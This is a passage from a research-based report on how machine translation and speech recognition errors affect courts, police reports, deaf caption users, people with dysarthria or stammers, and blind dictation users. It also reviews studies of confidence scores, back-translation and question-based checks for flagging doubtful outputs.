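Courts also receive machine translations from the people who appear before them. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes a British asylum appeal decided on October 5, 2026. A witness known as YR had written a letter confirming that the appellant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. YR first told the tribunal that his daughter had translated it. Judge CJ Williams then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt the text "to a formal affidavit format", as a chatbot might. When Williams asked about this, YR explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

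Williams called it unfortunate that the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing the stray sentence. The Home Office's representative objected that YR's evidence went beyond what the appellant himself had said about his political activities, but did not argue that the translation reduced the letter's weight, since a person had been involved in translating it.

A translation can create that kind of discrepancy. The letter called the appellant a "distinguished" member of the party, and a slightly inflated adjective could make an ordinary member sound prominent. There is no sign that ChatGPT did this. The daughter's comparison was a real check, and an independent translator could have repeated it using the Arabic original. But Williams found out about the software only because it had left an obvious trace. If ChatGPT had instead added a plausible sentence about a demonstration,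 a judge reading the English would have had no reason to ask how the letter had been translated.

Guidance for American immigration courts leaves such questions largely to individual judges. In February 2025 the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs those courts, withdrew a memo that had told judges to provide interpretation in a person's preferred language. The memo had also called for "reasonable access" to translation outside court for people completing applications or reading case documents, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR Acting Director rescinds guidance on language access in immigration court* (2025). EOIR argued that its judges and interpreters could handle routine language problems without a script, and said it would still follow the Justice Department's wider language plan. But less help with documents makes a free translation app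 more tempting for people in detention or without a lawyer.

Kocher's *AI Comes to Immigration Court* reports that another EOIR memo says AI is "not prohibited" in immigration court. This general permission does not settle whether a machine-translated statement needs a human translator's certificate, or who should pay for one.

### Transcripts, police reports and the original sound

Judges do not automatically trust human transcripts either. In the Ramirez-Mendoza case, the government submitted a transcript in which the FBI linguist had translated the Spanish into English. Brann declined to rely on the translated parts because the government had not called the linguist to explain her methods. In Kansas, two interpreters disagreed over whether Cruz-Zamora's "¿Cómo?" meant "How?" or "What do you mean?", which affects how confused he sounds. The court could hear from both interpreters because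 the camera had recorded the audio.

When software produces a transcript, the defence has no transcriber to cross-examine. An expert could explain how the software works in general, but not why it wrote a particular word. The defence therefore needs the recording even more than it does with a human transcript. It also needs the software's name and version, because another version might produce different text from the same audio.

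Speech recognisers tend to produce words that nobody said when the audio is poor, as in secret recordings and distorted phone calls. A silly invention does little harm, but a phrase like "killed a number of people", which Whisper invented in the 2023 tests, would not seem out of place in a murder inquiry. Replaying the audio may not fully solve the problem, because people who have read a transcript tend to hear the words they expect in an unclear recording. It is safer to have someone transcribe the passage before seeing the software's version.

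Investigators may regard such transcripts as a convenience. The FBI classed transcription and summarising tools as "low-impact" in its 2025 list of AI systems, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. This exempts them from the strict federal requirements for testing and appeals, which apply only to high-impact uses. The Department of Homeland Security once reasoned similarly about language tools because a human reviews the output. Just Security objected that the information may still feed an investigation or a prosecution, and that people tend to defer to automated results. The objection is strongest when the reviewer cannot understand the recording and can do little more than read the English.

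Like an AI scribe, software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio transcribes the encounter and then selects what to include. The officer who reviews the draft was at the scene and can correct a wrong street name, but may not notice that the draft leaves out a suspect's "I don't understand" or "Do I have to?" The consent cases depended on those words. The suspect may not see the report until there are charges, and the officer who approved it may be the main witness for the prosecution.

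For that reason the recording alone may not be enough. If a sentence in the report does not match the audio, a defence lawyer needs to know whether the officer added it from memory or the software produced it. The lawyer can tell only from the first draft, saved before the officer edited it. If the conversation went through a translation app, the lawyer also needs the text that the app displayed or spoke, which a body camera pointed at the suspect may not have captured.

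## Captions, dictation and speech recognition for disabled people

A deaf student who doubts a caption cannot check it by listening to the recording, as a hearing lawyer can with a transcript. Other disabled people depend on software to recognize their own speech. Someone with slurred speech may need it so that strangers can understand them, and a blind person who dictates a message has to check it for mistakes by ear.

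### Captions in classes and on television

A caption error can be as hard to notice as a translation error. *6 Reasons Why Automatic Captions Are a Big Problem*, a captioning advocate's blog post, describes a recipe video whose speaker said not to preheat the oven and to broil the food for a few minutes. The automatic captions added preheating and 40 minutes of cooking. Many recipes start by heating the oven, so a deaf viewer would have had little reason to doubt the captions.

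Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, tested 11 services on three-minute extracts from university lectures in June 2023. The average word error rate was 7.0% for native English speakers and 10.2% for lecturers who spoke English as a second language. For native speakers, Whisper large-v2 had the lowest rate, at 2.9%, and Google the highest, at 20.1%. The lecturers spoke at about 148 words a minute, so a rate of 7% means roughly ten errors every minute. Error rates for individual English transcripts ranged from 0% to 53.8%, so a service's average is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular lecture.

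Those figures come from finished recordings, but classroom captions have to appear live. When the services transcribed English audio as a stream, their average error rate rose from 9.4% to 10.9%. Giving the software a list of names and abbreviations beforehand made little difference. The researchers also chose recordings of reasonable quality and used only passages where the lecturer spoke alone. A seminar or meeting is harder to caption because people interrupt one another, and a reader may not know whose words are on the screen.

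The traditional alternative is a trained captioner who types what people say as they say it, a service called CART (communication access real-time translation). Providers claim that CART is at least 98% accurate, but *Social, Environmental, and Technical* (2021) points out that this figure includes later corrections and that live accuracy is lower. *CARTGPT* (2025) describes software that corrects a captioner's text using a language model and an automatic transcript. On 39.7 hours of medical, technical and conversational speech, the software improved word accuracy by 5.6% over the captioner alone and by 17.3% over a leading speech recogniser, so the captioner must have been considerably more accurate than the recogniser.

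On American television, automatic and broadcast captions are closer in quality. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) showed clips from live programmes to 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. Each clip had either the original broadcast captions or automatic ones from AppTek, which supplies American broadcasters. Viewers rated the captions' quality and their own understanding from 1 to 7.

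| Captions | Quality | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, delay removed | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Broadcast, original delay (about 8.5 seconds on average) | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic, no delay | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Automatic, two-second delay | 4.81 | 5.49 |

Viewers rated the two captioning methods about equally when neither had a delay, and the long broadcast delay lowered ratings far more than the choice of method did. The delay lowered hard-of-hearing viewers' ratings by about two points, probably because many of them listen while they read. One participant wrote, "I would rather have incomplete captions in sync with the spoken words". In a meeting, an eight-second delay would also make it hard for a deaf person to join in, since the others might have moved on before that person had read the question.

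The captions may not have been equally accurate, despite their equal ratings. The broadcast captions often dropped whole stretches of speech, which a viewer who cannot hear might not notice. The researchers did not test what participants had understood, and they could not confirm how the broadcasters had made their captions, although people probably wrote most of them. Expectations also affect ratings. In *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024), several viewers noticed errors but called the captions "alright" because they expected live captions to be poor.

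### Which errors matter to caption readers

Broadcasters have defended automatic captions by comparing error rates. In the television study, AppTek's captions had an average word error rate of 17.2%, compared with 33.8% for the broadcast captions, yet viewers liked both about equally. Human captioners tend to shorten and paraphrase, which raises their word error rate even when they keep the meaning, so the measure exaggerates the advantage of software over people.

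Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, tried to build a better measure from the way deaf people read. Earlier research suggested that many deaf readers concentrate on key words and skip words they can predict. The researchers' measure, called ACE (Automated-Caption Evaluation), gives each error an impact score:

I = 0.65E + 0.35D

E is high if the context makes the correct word hard to guess. D is high if the wrong word's meaning is far from the right one's. The weights come from an earlier experiment in which 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people answered questions about passages containing recognition errors. For a sentence of N words with n errors, the overall score is

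ACE = (largest I in the sentence) / (log N − log n)

The worst error in a caption affects its ACE score most, and the score rises as errors become more frequent, so lower is better. In one example, a caption turned "the lead recruiter for each of those teams" into "relief worker for each of those chains". Another caption of the same sentence lost five small words, including "on", "to" and "of". Both had five errors in 20 words, a word error rate of 25%, but ACE scored the first at 0.65 and the second at 0.28.

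Thirty other deaf and hard-of-hearing people then used a ten-level scale to rate 45 pairs of captions with equal word error rates. They preferred the captions that scored better on ACE, by a median of 2.5 points. However, the correct text stayed at the top of the screen, so the participants could see each caption's errors, which caption readers normally cannot.

ACE can also underrate the loss of short words that reverse a meaning. For a missing word, D is 0.05 times the number of letters, so losing "not" gives 0.15 while losing "information" gives 0.55. A caption that omits "not" from a safety warning could still score well unless the context made the word hard to predict.

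Thompson and colleagues included the newer version, ACE2, in their 2026 study. They also used NER, in which trained evaluators grade each error by severity and count missing speaker labels and faulty punctuation. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with viewers' quality ratings across the 70 clips, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (perfect correlation).

| Measure | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
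|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| ACE2 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

All three measures were much worse at separating good automatic captions from bad ones. Word error rates varied less among the automatic captions, which would weaken their correlation with viewers' ratings, but NER scores varied more and their correlation also fell. Viewers may have missed many of the software's errors, since a wrong word may fit the context, whereas a missing sentence can leave an obvious gap. If so, ratings from people who cannot hear the speech are not enough to judge a measure by, although they are good evidence of what watching the captions is like.

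Accuracy had a clearer effect in a small German study. For *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) showed 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people a science video in four parts, with caption error rates of about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%. Participants found the captions significantly easier to understand at 2% or 5% than at 10% or 15%. This suggests that captions become noticeably harder to understand somewhere between 5% and 10%, though some parts of the video may have been harder to follow than others. Word error rates usually ignore capitalisation and punctuation, but participants rated them almost as important as accurate words.

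### Telephone calls and emergencies

Captioned telephones show a person with hearing loss what the other caller is saying. In the United States, human communications assistants used to produce the captions, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) now allows automatic ones. It first accepted fully automatic captions in 2018, on the basis of a study by the research organisation MITRE. In August 2021, it allowed the provider CaptionCall to use speech recognition when no assistant was free. According to Speech Technology Magazine's *Clear2Connect Coalition Strongly Opposes FCC Decision on Captioning with Automatic Speech Recognition*, a coalition of critics objected that the MITRE study used ideal laboratory conditions.

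Malloy notes in *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics Working Group Final Report* that captioned telephones had existed in the United States since 2004 without a well-defined industry standard for caption quality. MITRE set up a working group in 2023, and its *Caption Quality Measures and Metrics Working Group Final Report* (2024) sets out ways to test accuracy and delay. The closest recent evidence comes from Beck and colleagues' role-played customer-service calls, where error rates were about twice as high for some accents as for general American English. Poor connections would add errors.

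A caller whose captions fail may need help immediately. TLPC's *IP CTS Reply Comment* (2024), a filing by a University of Colorado law clinic, argues that users must be able to switch to a human assistant during a call. A choice of providers does not help someone whose captions turn to nonsense while a doctor is explaining test results. NDRN's *Clear2Connect Coalition Comments on FCC Efforts to Modernize the Internet Protocol* warns that automatic services without testing and standards could leave disabled people unable to reach emergency services.

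There is very little evidence about captions in public emergencies. ReBecca (2023), a resident of Hawaii's Big Island, asked the World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility editors for accuracy statistics on automatic captions. She wrote that officials usually made emergency announcements on Facebook Live, in a year of volcanic activity, earthquakes, and hurricane and tsunami warnings. Place names are a particular concern, because speech recognisers often get unfamiliar names wrong and evacuation orders depend on them. The television study does not fill this gap, because its clips came from news, financial programmes, sport, talk shows and competitions.

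### Speech that recognisers get wrong

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, which can make speech slurred, slow or imprecise. For *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on September 17 and 18, 2025, using recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement.

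| Severity (speakers) | Lowest word error rate | Highest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (2) | 0.9%, GPT-4o | 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Moderate (2) | 17.7%, Whisper large-v3 | 31.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Severe (4) | 51.8%, AssemblyAI | 68.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

These figures are only a rough guide because each of the milder groups had just two speakers. The error rates may also be lower than in everyday use, since the speakers wore headset microphones and the recordings are public, so some models may have been trained on them. Even so, no service was usable for severe dysarthria. GPT-4o sometimes produced text in another language, and instructing it to transcribe the English word for word cut its error rate for severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%.

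Giving a model information about the speaker's condition does not seem to improve its transcription much. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) compares models given correct and incorrect clinical descriptions of a voice. One model, Voxtral-Small, did equally well with either, and another did slightly better with correct descriptions in some conditions.

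Training on disordered speech helps much more. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) gave research teams about 290 hours of training recordings, mostly from people with Parkinson's disease. The teams' models then transcribed people whose voices were not in the training data. The best model, an adapted version of NVIDIA's Parakeet, had an error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for an unadapted Whisper large-v2 and 22.81% for the newer Whisper large-v3. The scoring was generous, since it accepted transcripts with or without hesitations, whichever gave the lower error rate. Three-quarters of the test speech came from people with Parkinson's, so the result may not apply to severe cerebral palsy.

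A speech recognition model can also be adapted to one person's voice. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, and his colleague Fernando Lobo describe adapting Whisper to Condado's speech. They left the original model's parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones on a few hundred recorded phrases. On 100 new phrases, the error rate fell from 30% to 12% for Whisper large-v3 and from 49% to 17% for the smaller medium version.

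Condado then built a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice. He types slowly, and strangers often give up on a conversation before he can make himself understood. Unlike a deaf caption reader, he can check the output, because he can hear what the app says and correct it. All processing happens on his own equipment, which matters because a recording of his voice reveals his disability. The results come from one speaker with unusual technical skill, but Condado and Lobo published their method and estimate that others would need a few hours of recordings and a couple of days of computing.

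For people who stammer, an accurate transcript could mean the exact sounds they made or the sentence they intended. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 openly available models both ways on 3,430 recordings. NVIDIA's Canary was best at recovering the intended words, with an error rate of 13.85%. Another NVIDIA model, with a CTC decoder that relies less on earlier text, was best at transcribing the exact speech, with an error rate of 17.2%, but ranked fifth for the intended words.

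A speech therapist needs a transcript that keeps stammered repetitions, while someone dictating an email wants them removed. Trying to remove them can also introduce errors. When one speaker repeated "the" and part of "therapy" before completing "I had therapy", Canary produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." *Cripping AI* (2026) criticises captioning systems that delete stammered speech by default, because this treats fluent speech as the only acceptable kind. Letting the speaker choose may be the best solution. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 people, including adults who stammer and speech therapists, and found that research priorities often differed from their needs.

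Many deaf people speak with an accent that recognisers handle badly. *Social, Environmental, and Technical* cites a test in which a Microsoft system's error rate was 18% for hearing speakers and 78% for deaf speakers. *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026) cites rates above 70% even for deaf people whose speech is highly intelligible. The Microsoft figure is at least five years old, so current systems may do better, but *EvolveCaptions* (2025) describes consistently poor results and proposes adapting the recogniser to each speaker during the conversation. A deaf employee who speaks clearly in a meeting may find a false sentence attributed to them in the captions, though they can read it and object. In 2023, Whisper fabricated text slightly more often for people with aphasia, who may find an error harder to correct because aphasia can affect both reading and speaking.

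### Dictation without seeing the text

Blind people can have a synthetic voice read their dictated text back, but this is an unreliable way to find errors. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) cites an experiment in which blind participants identified 42% of recognition errors by ear and sighted participants 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The blind participants' long experience with synthetic speech evidently gave them little advantage. In another experiment, sighted people missed about half the errors when the voice read at 200 words a minute.

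Suppose a blind person dictates a 300-word email and the software gets 5% of the words wrong, for a total of 15 mistakes. A person who finds 42% of them will send the email with about nine left. Some mistakes can't be found by listening to whole words, such as "there" in place of "their", because the two sound the same. To find these, the user would have to go through the text letter by letter, which takes much longer.

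Slowing the whole playback also takes time. The 2024 experiment slowed only the words for which the recogniser had low confidence, which added 7% to the time people took to review a message. The method depends on the recogniser having low confidence in the words it gets wrong.

Many blind adults interviewed for *Perceptions of Blind Adults on Non-Visual Mobile Text Entry* (2024) preferred dictation because it was faster than the alternatives, even if they had to dictate a message several times to get it right. They also complained about its accuracy, and one described trouble when pausing to think. Repeating a message is a reasonable fix for a short text to a friend but less suitable for a job application, since the second attempt may correct the first error and introduce another.

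People with motor impairments can often see a mistake on the screen but may find it slow or painful to fix by hand. If they correct it by voice, they depend on the recogniser that made the mistake. For someone who also has dysarthria, as many people with cerebral palsy do, the recogniser may get the same difficult word wrong each time. Tests that report only the error rate don't show how much work these corrections take, and none of the studies of dysarthria above measured how long people took to produce a correct text.

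### Automatic sign-language translation

Many deaf people have a sign language as their first language and read captions in a second. Software that translates signing into text, or text into an animated signer, could therefore be more useful to them than better captions. This software is much less developed than speech recognition or text translation. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026), a survey by deaf and hearing researchers, describes its performance as still limited.

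The survey also reports that deaf people have strongly criticized much early work for showing little understanding of sign languages and involving little contact with the people who use them. Signers use the face and body as well as the hands, and in many sign languages a headshake can make a sentence negative. A system that tracked only the hands could turn "I don't have chest pain" into "I have chest pain." Neither a deaf patient nor a doctor who doesn't sign could compare the two versions. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) argues that the field needs better tests than BLEU, which mainly rewards matching words.

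### Replacing human captioners

The case for automatic captions is strongest when the alternative is no captions. Human captioners are scarce and expensive, and users usually have to book them in advance, which is impossible for an unplanned conversation in a corridor. In that situation, a deaf employee can still open an app on their phone. Automatic captions can also be more private, since no stranger has to listen to a call with a doctor or a bank. The privacy advantage is smaller if the app sends the audio to a company's servers, but software that runs entirely on the phone avoids that problem.

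Institutions can also use cheap captions to avoid paying for better ones. Thompson and colleagues write that speech recognition has increasingly replaced human captioners on live television over the past decade, drawing a "storm of consumer complaints". The National Association of the Deaf has petitioned American regulators over inaccurate, late and incomplete captions. The National Deaf Center, which advises colleges, says that automatic captions do not give students equitable access. Millett, in *Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Captioning for Students Who are Deaf*, argues that schools should require proof of accuracy before they treat the technology as an accommodation for deaf students.

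Television viewers preferred automatic captions to broadcast captions that arrived eight seconds late, which weakens any general claim that automatic captions are worse. But a broadcaster could also shorten the delay and keep its captioners. A university that replaces CART in a chemistry lecture saves the captioner's fee, but the deaf student then has to work out which words are wrong. The evidence gives less support for this change, because captioners clearly outperformed software on the mixture of medical, technical and conversational speech in the *CARTGPT* tests.

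Volunteers could correct automatic captions at lower cost. In the German study, groups of three hearing people without professional training edited live captions and cut the average error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%. The edited captions were still less accurate than the version with a 5% error rate, which deaf participants had found easy to understand. Editing also took most of the volunteers' attention, and 33 of the 60 editors said they could not follow the video's content at all. Classmates who volunteered to correct captions might therefore miss much of the lecture.

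## Showing users how reliable an output is

Faulty captions would be safer for a deaf student if the software marked the words that were probably wrong. A doctor who reads no Chinese could hold back a translated leaflet if the software flagged a doubtful sentence. Several methods can produce such warnings, but all of them miss some errors, and a warning does little for someone who has no other way to find out what the source said.

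### Confidence and calibration

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a speech recogniser gives each word to show how likely it is to be correct. The score is often taken directly from the probability the recogniser's decoder assigned to the word. Scores are well calibrated if they match the proportion of words that are correct, so that about 90% of words with a score of 0.9 are correct.

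A recogniser can give high scores to a sentence that nobody said, because each word's probability depends partly on the words before it. After "thanks for", the word "watching" is likely even if the recording contains only traffic noise. The first invented word may get a low score, but the words after it can fit so well that they look reliable. An omitted word has no score, because only words in the output are scored.

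Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, compared the scores of nine recognisers on 90 English recordings. Google's average confidence was 0.94, although its word error rate was 24%. IBM's average was 0.87 and its error rate 15%, which is a much better match. (The comparison is rough, since error rates include omitted words.)

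Confidence scores can match a recogniser's accuracy on average and still not help users find errors. If a recogniser got 94% of words right and gave every word a score of 0.94, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from the scores which words were wrong. To produce warnings, a designer has to choose a threshold and mark every word that scores below it. Kuhn and colleagues used the best possible threshold for each transcript, which they could find only because they knew where the errors were. Even so, depending on the recogniser, only 41% to 55% of the marked words were wrong, and only 36% to 64% of the errors were marked. The designer of a real product would have to guess the threshold and would probably do worse.

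Developers can reduce overconfidence with a technique called temperature scaling. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for candidate word i, its probability becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum covers all the candidates. A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two candidates that have raw scores of 4 and 0, the favourite has a probability of 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. The chosen word stays the same, and only the stated confidence changes. But overconfidence on speech unlike the training data is hard to remove, and Kuhn and colleagues cite research suggesting that scores become less reliable as recognisers make more errors. People with slurred speech or an unfamiliar accent may therefore get both the worst transcripts and the worst warnings.

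### Other ways to find doubtful passages

| Signal | How the software produces it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word confidence | Uses the decoder's probability for each word | Fluent inventions and omitted words |
| Disagreement | Runs the same source twice, or through two systems, and compares the outputs | Mistakes that both outputs share |
| Quality estimation | Scores the source and translation with a network trained on human ratings | One dangerous word in a sentence that is otherwise good |
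| Back-translation | Translates the output back into the source language | Errors that the return translation repairs |
| Question-based check | Answers the same questions from the source and the back-translation | Anything that no question covers |
| Refusal | Withholds an output that scores badly on another signal | Errors in outputs that score well |

In the 2023 tests, comparing two Whisper runs on the same audio revealed fabricated text, but this method misses any fabrication that is the same in both runs. Comparing transcripts from two companies' systems should catch more, since other companies' systems did not fabricate comparable text for the same segments. Comparing outputs is harder for translation, because two correct translations of a sentence can share few words.

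Anyone can produce a back-translation with a free app, but it combines the errors of two translations. The second translation can garble a good Spanish sentence, making it look wrong, or turn a bad one into correct English. Suppose software translates "You have a cold" word for word as *Tiene un frío*, which is not how Spanish speakers describe the illness. A word-for-word translation back into English gives "You have a cold".

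Researchers disagree about how likely errors are to be hidden when a translation is translated back into the user's language. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, argue that a high-quality system is unlikely to hide errors in this step and will at worst add new ones, which would make users too cautious. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, warn that translating back can correct errors and so conceal them. The experiment by Mehandru and colleagues gives some support to both views.

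### Physicians who could not read the translation

Mehandru and colleagues recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, which Google Translate had put into Chinese, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They did this first without help and then with an aid, which was a quality-estimation label for 30 of them and a back-translation by Google Translate for the other 35. The researchers had deliberately chosen many difficult sentences, and three bilingual physicians had already judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate.

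The labels came from a 2021 version of COMET-QE, a network that scores a translation from −1 to 1. Because such scores mean little to a doctor, the researchers replaced them with three descriptions. Translations that scored above 0.101 were labelled "consistent with the source", those between 0.072 and 0.101 were described as keeping most of the meaning, and those with lower scores were described as missing significant parts. A difference of 0.03 could move a sentence from the best label to the worst.

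The main measure added the physician's stated confidence to the score for a correct decision and subtracted it for a wrong one. Quality estimation raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation left it almost unchanged, at 8.6 compared with 7.9. But back-translation was much more effective for dangerous translations.

| English sentence | Clinical risk of the Chinese version | Correctly withheld, back-translation | Correctly withheld, quality estimation |
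|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of epilepsy, with three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics, with doses and times | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Advice to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels explain much of this, because COMET-QE gave its lowest label to only two of the nine translations that the bilingual physicians had rated moderately risky or worse. It classed both of the high-risk translations, about the antibiotics and the knee, as keeping most of the meaning, so a physician who trusted the label had a reason to hand them over. Back-translation let physicians see errors for themselves, but those who used it judged adequate translations less well than the quality-estimation group did. Relying on back-translation alone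 is also risky, since more than two-thirds of the physicians who saw one for the painkiller sentence still approved a faulty translation.

The physicians preferred quality estimation to back-translation, even though quality estimation was worse at catching dangerous errors. They rated their confidence in using it at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for back-translation. Mehandru and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people tried to book a hotel room in a language they did not speak. Back-translation made them more confident but did not improve the translations. Users' confidence is therefore a poor measure of how well such an aid works.

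If the hospital's software had displayed only the translations with the best label, it would have withheld 14 of the 28, including seven of the nine risky ones but also five of the 15 adequate ones. Two of the 14 it displayed would still have carried a moderate risk. Refusing to translate half of a leaflet is acceptable if an interpreter can translate that half, but otherwise the patient may go home with incomplete instructions.

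A transcript also has to show where the system left out a passage. When Whisper discards a passage as silence, the finished transcript has no mark where the passage was. A note such as "unclear speech, four seconds" would let a reader ask what was said.

### Checking a translation with questions

AskQE, a method Ki and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces a general score with questions about the content. A language model lists the facts in an English sentence, and another program discards any that the sentence does not support. Meta's 2024 model Llama-3 70B then writes questions about the sentence and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation of the output into English. If the original reads "Take one tablet twice a day for seven days" and the back-translation reads "once a day", the question "How often should you take the tablet?" gets two different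 answers.

For N questions, the overall score is the average similarity between the two answers:

score = (1/N) Σ D(answer from source, answer from back-translation)

D can be as simple as the share of words that the answers have in common. In translations with planted errors, the average score was 0.815 for spelling mistakes and 0.496 for changes of meaning. The difference was much smaller for errors that translation systems had actually made in biomedical texts, where sentences without a marked error scored 0.736 and those with a critical error scored 0.688. A user would struggle to tell from the score alone whether a sentence had a critical error.

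The researchers also simulated the decision to accept or reject these natural translations. Decisions based on AskQE matched those based on professional translators' error markings 75.75% of the time, compared with 59.57% to 68.85% for the established automatic measures. But accepting nearly every translation would apparently have been almost as accurate as using AskQE's score. The researchers also tried a rule that rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, and it was right 74.19% of the time. That rule must have rejected very few translations, because sentences had an average of 3.4 questions each.

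The method has trouble with changes of emphasis, such as "small" becoming "very small". It could also miss a separate invented sentence, because all the questions come from the source. If a translation correctly gave the dose and then added that a nurse would visit on Monday, every question about the dose would still get matching answers.

### Deciding whether to share a translation

Questions about a translation may be more useful to a person who can see them than to a program that averages the results. Ki and colleagues divided 72 English speakers into four groups of 18 for an experiment on sharing COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, half of them unsafe, first without help and then with one kind of feedback. One group saw suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish, the second read a short assessment by Llama-3 70B, the third saw a back-translation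 by Google Translate, and the fourth saw a table of questions with both sets of answers.

| Feedback | Right about safe translations | Right about unsafe translations | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all groups) | 73.3% | 50.9% | – |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| Written assessment | 70.9% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
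| Question table | 84.8% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

Highlights were the only feedback that did not significantly improve decisions. They marked Spanish words, which the participants could not read, and one participant doubted that they would be "helpful to anyone except people who already know Spanish". The written assessments helped people reject unsafe translations but also led some to abandon correct decisions. Participants still gave the assessments the same average helpfulness rating as back-translation and the question table, 4.39 out of 5.

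The question table had the best results overall, but its advantage over back-translation was not statistically significant. The group that used it had also been the most accurate before seeing any feedback. That group's overall accuracy rose from 65.9% to 76.5%, while the back-translation group's rose from 60.3% to 71.6%, a slightly larger gain. An institution could therefore start with back-translation, which is simpler to provide.

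Even with the question table, people approved 31% of the unsafe translations. The test was also easy in some ways, because the sentences were short, Spanish is one of the languages that software translates best, and the back-translations were good. Language models have often invented text when translating a language such as Dinka into English, so a frightening back-translation from it might be unrelated to the quality of the original output.

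### Marked words in captions

Caption readers have a harder task than someone deciding whether to send a leaflet, because they must notice a warning while the speaker keeps talking. Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, showed 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people videos of simulated business meetings. The captions had an average word error rate of 23.2% and showed uncertain words in italics, underlined, in bold yellow or without any mark.

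Many participants liked the idea of marked captions before they tried them, but 86.4% then ranked the unmarked captions first. They most often complained that the marks were distracting, since they were already dividing their attention between the text and the other person's face. They also believed that the marked captions contained more errors, although the error rates were the same. This belief isn't necessarily a reason to reject the marks, because nearly a quarter of the words were wrong, and people who thought the unmarked captions were more accurate may have trusted them too much. The study measured opinions, not whether the marks helped anyone understand more or avoid a mistake.

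A newer study, *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025), found a similar conflict between usefulness and distraction. Twenty-four deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils aged 13 to 19 wore glasses that displayed captions of lessons in Sinhala, produced by Microsoft's Azure recogniser. All four ways of marking uncertain words distracted the pupils more than no marking did, but they still preferred a wavy red underline, familiar from word processors, to plain captions. During the design work, one pupil said that knowing which words were doubtful would let the pupil stop reading them and watch the speaker's lips.

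According to research cited in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, hard-of-hearing participants were more open to marks on possibly incorrect words than deaf participants, some of whom disliked them. One reason may be that some viewers have no way to check a marked word. Hard-of-hearing viewers can listen more closely and some viewers can lip-read, but a deaf viewer who does not lip-read learns only that the word may be wrong.

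Captions can change the look of some words without distracting readers. In *Evaluating the Benefit of Highlighting Key Words in Captions* (2019), deaf and hard-of-hearing participants rated captions with important words highlighted as easier to follow than plain ones (3.9 compared with 3.32) and did not find the highlighting distracting. But those highlights showed readers where to look, whereas a mark of uncertainty leaves them to work out whether a word is right in the second or two before the next line appears.

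Marks did not help people who could hear the speech, either. Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 native German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while the recording played, without pausing it. They removed 47% of the errors with no marks, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words, and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. These differences could easily be due to chance. With the lighter marking, people were more likely to edit underlined words than others, so they did notice the lines. The lines presumably didn't help because many were under correct words and many errors had no line.

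### How often a warning is right

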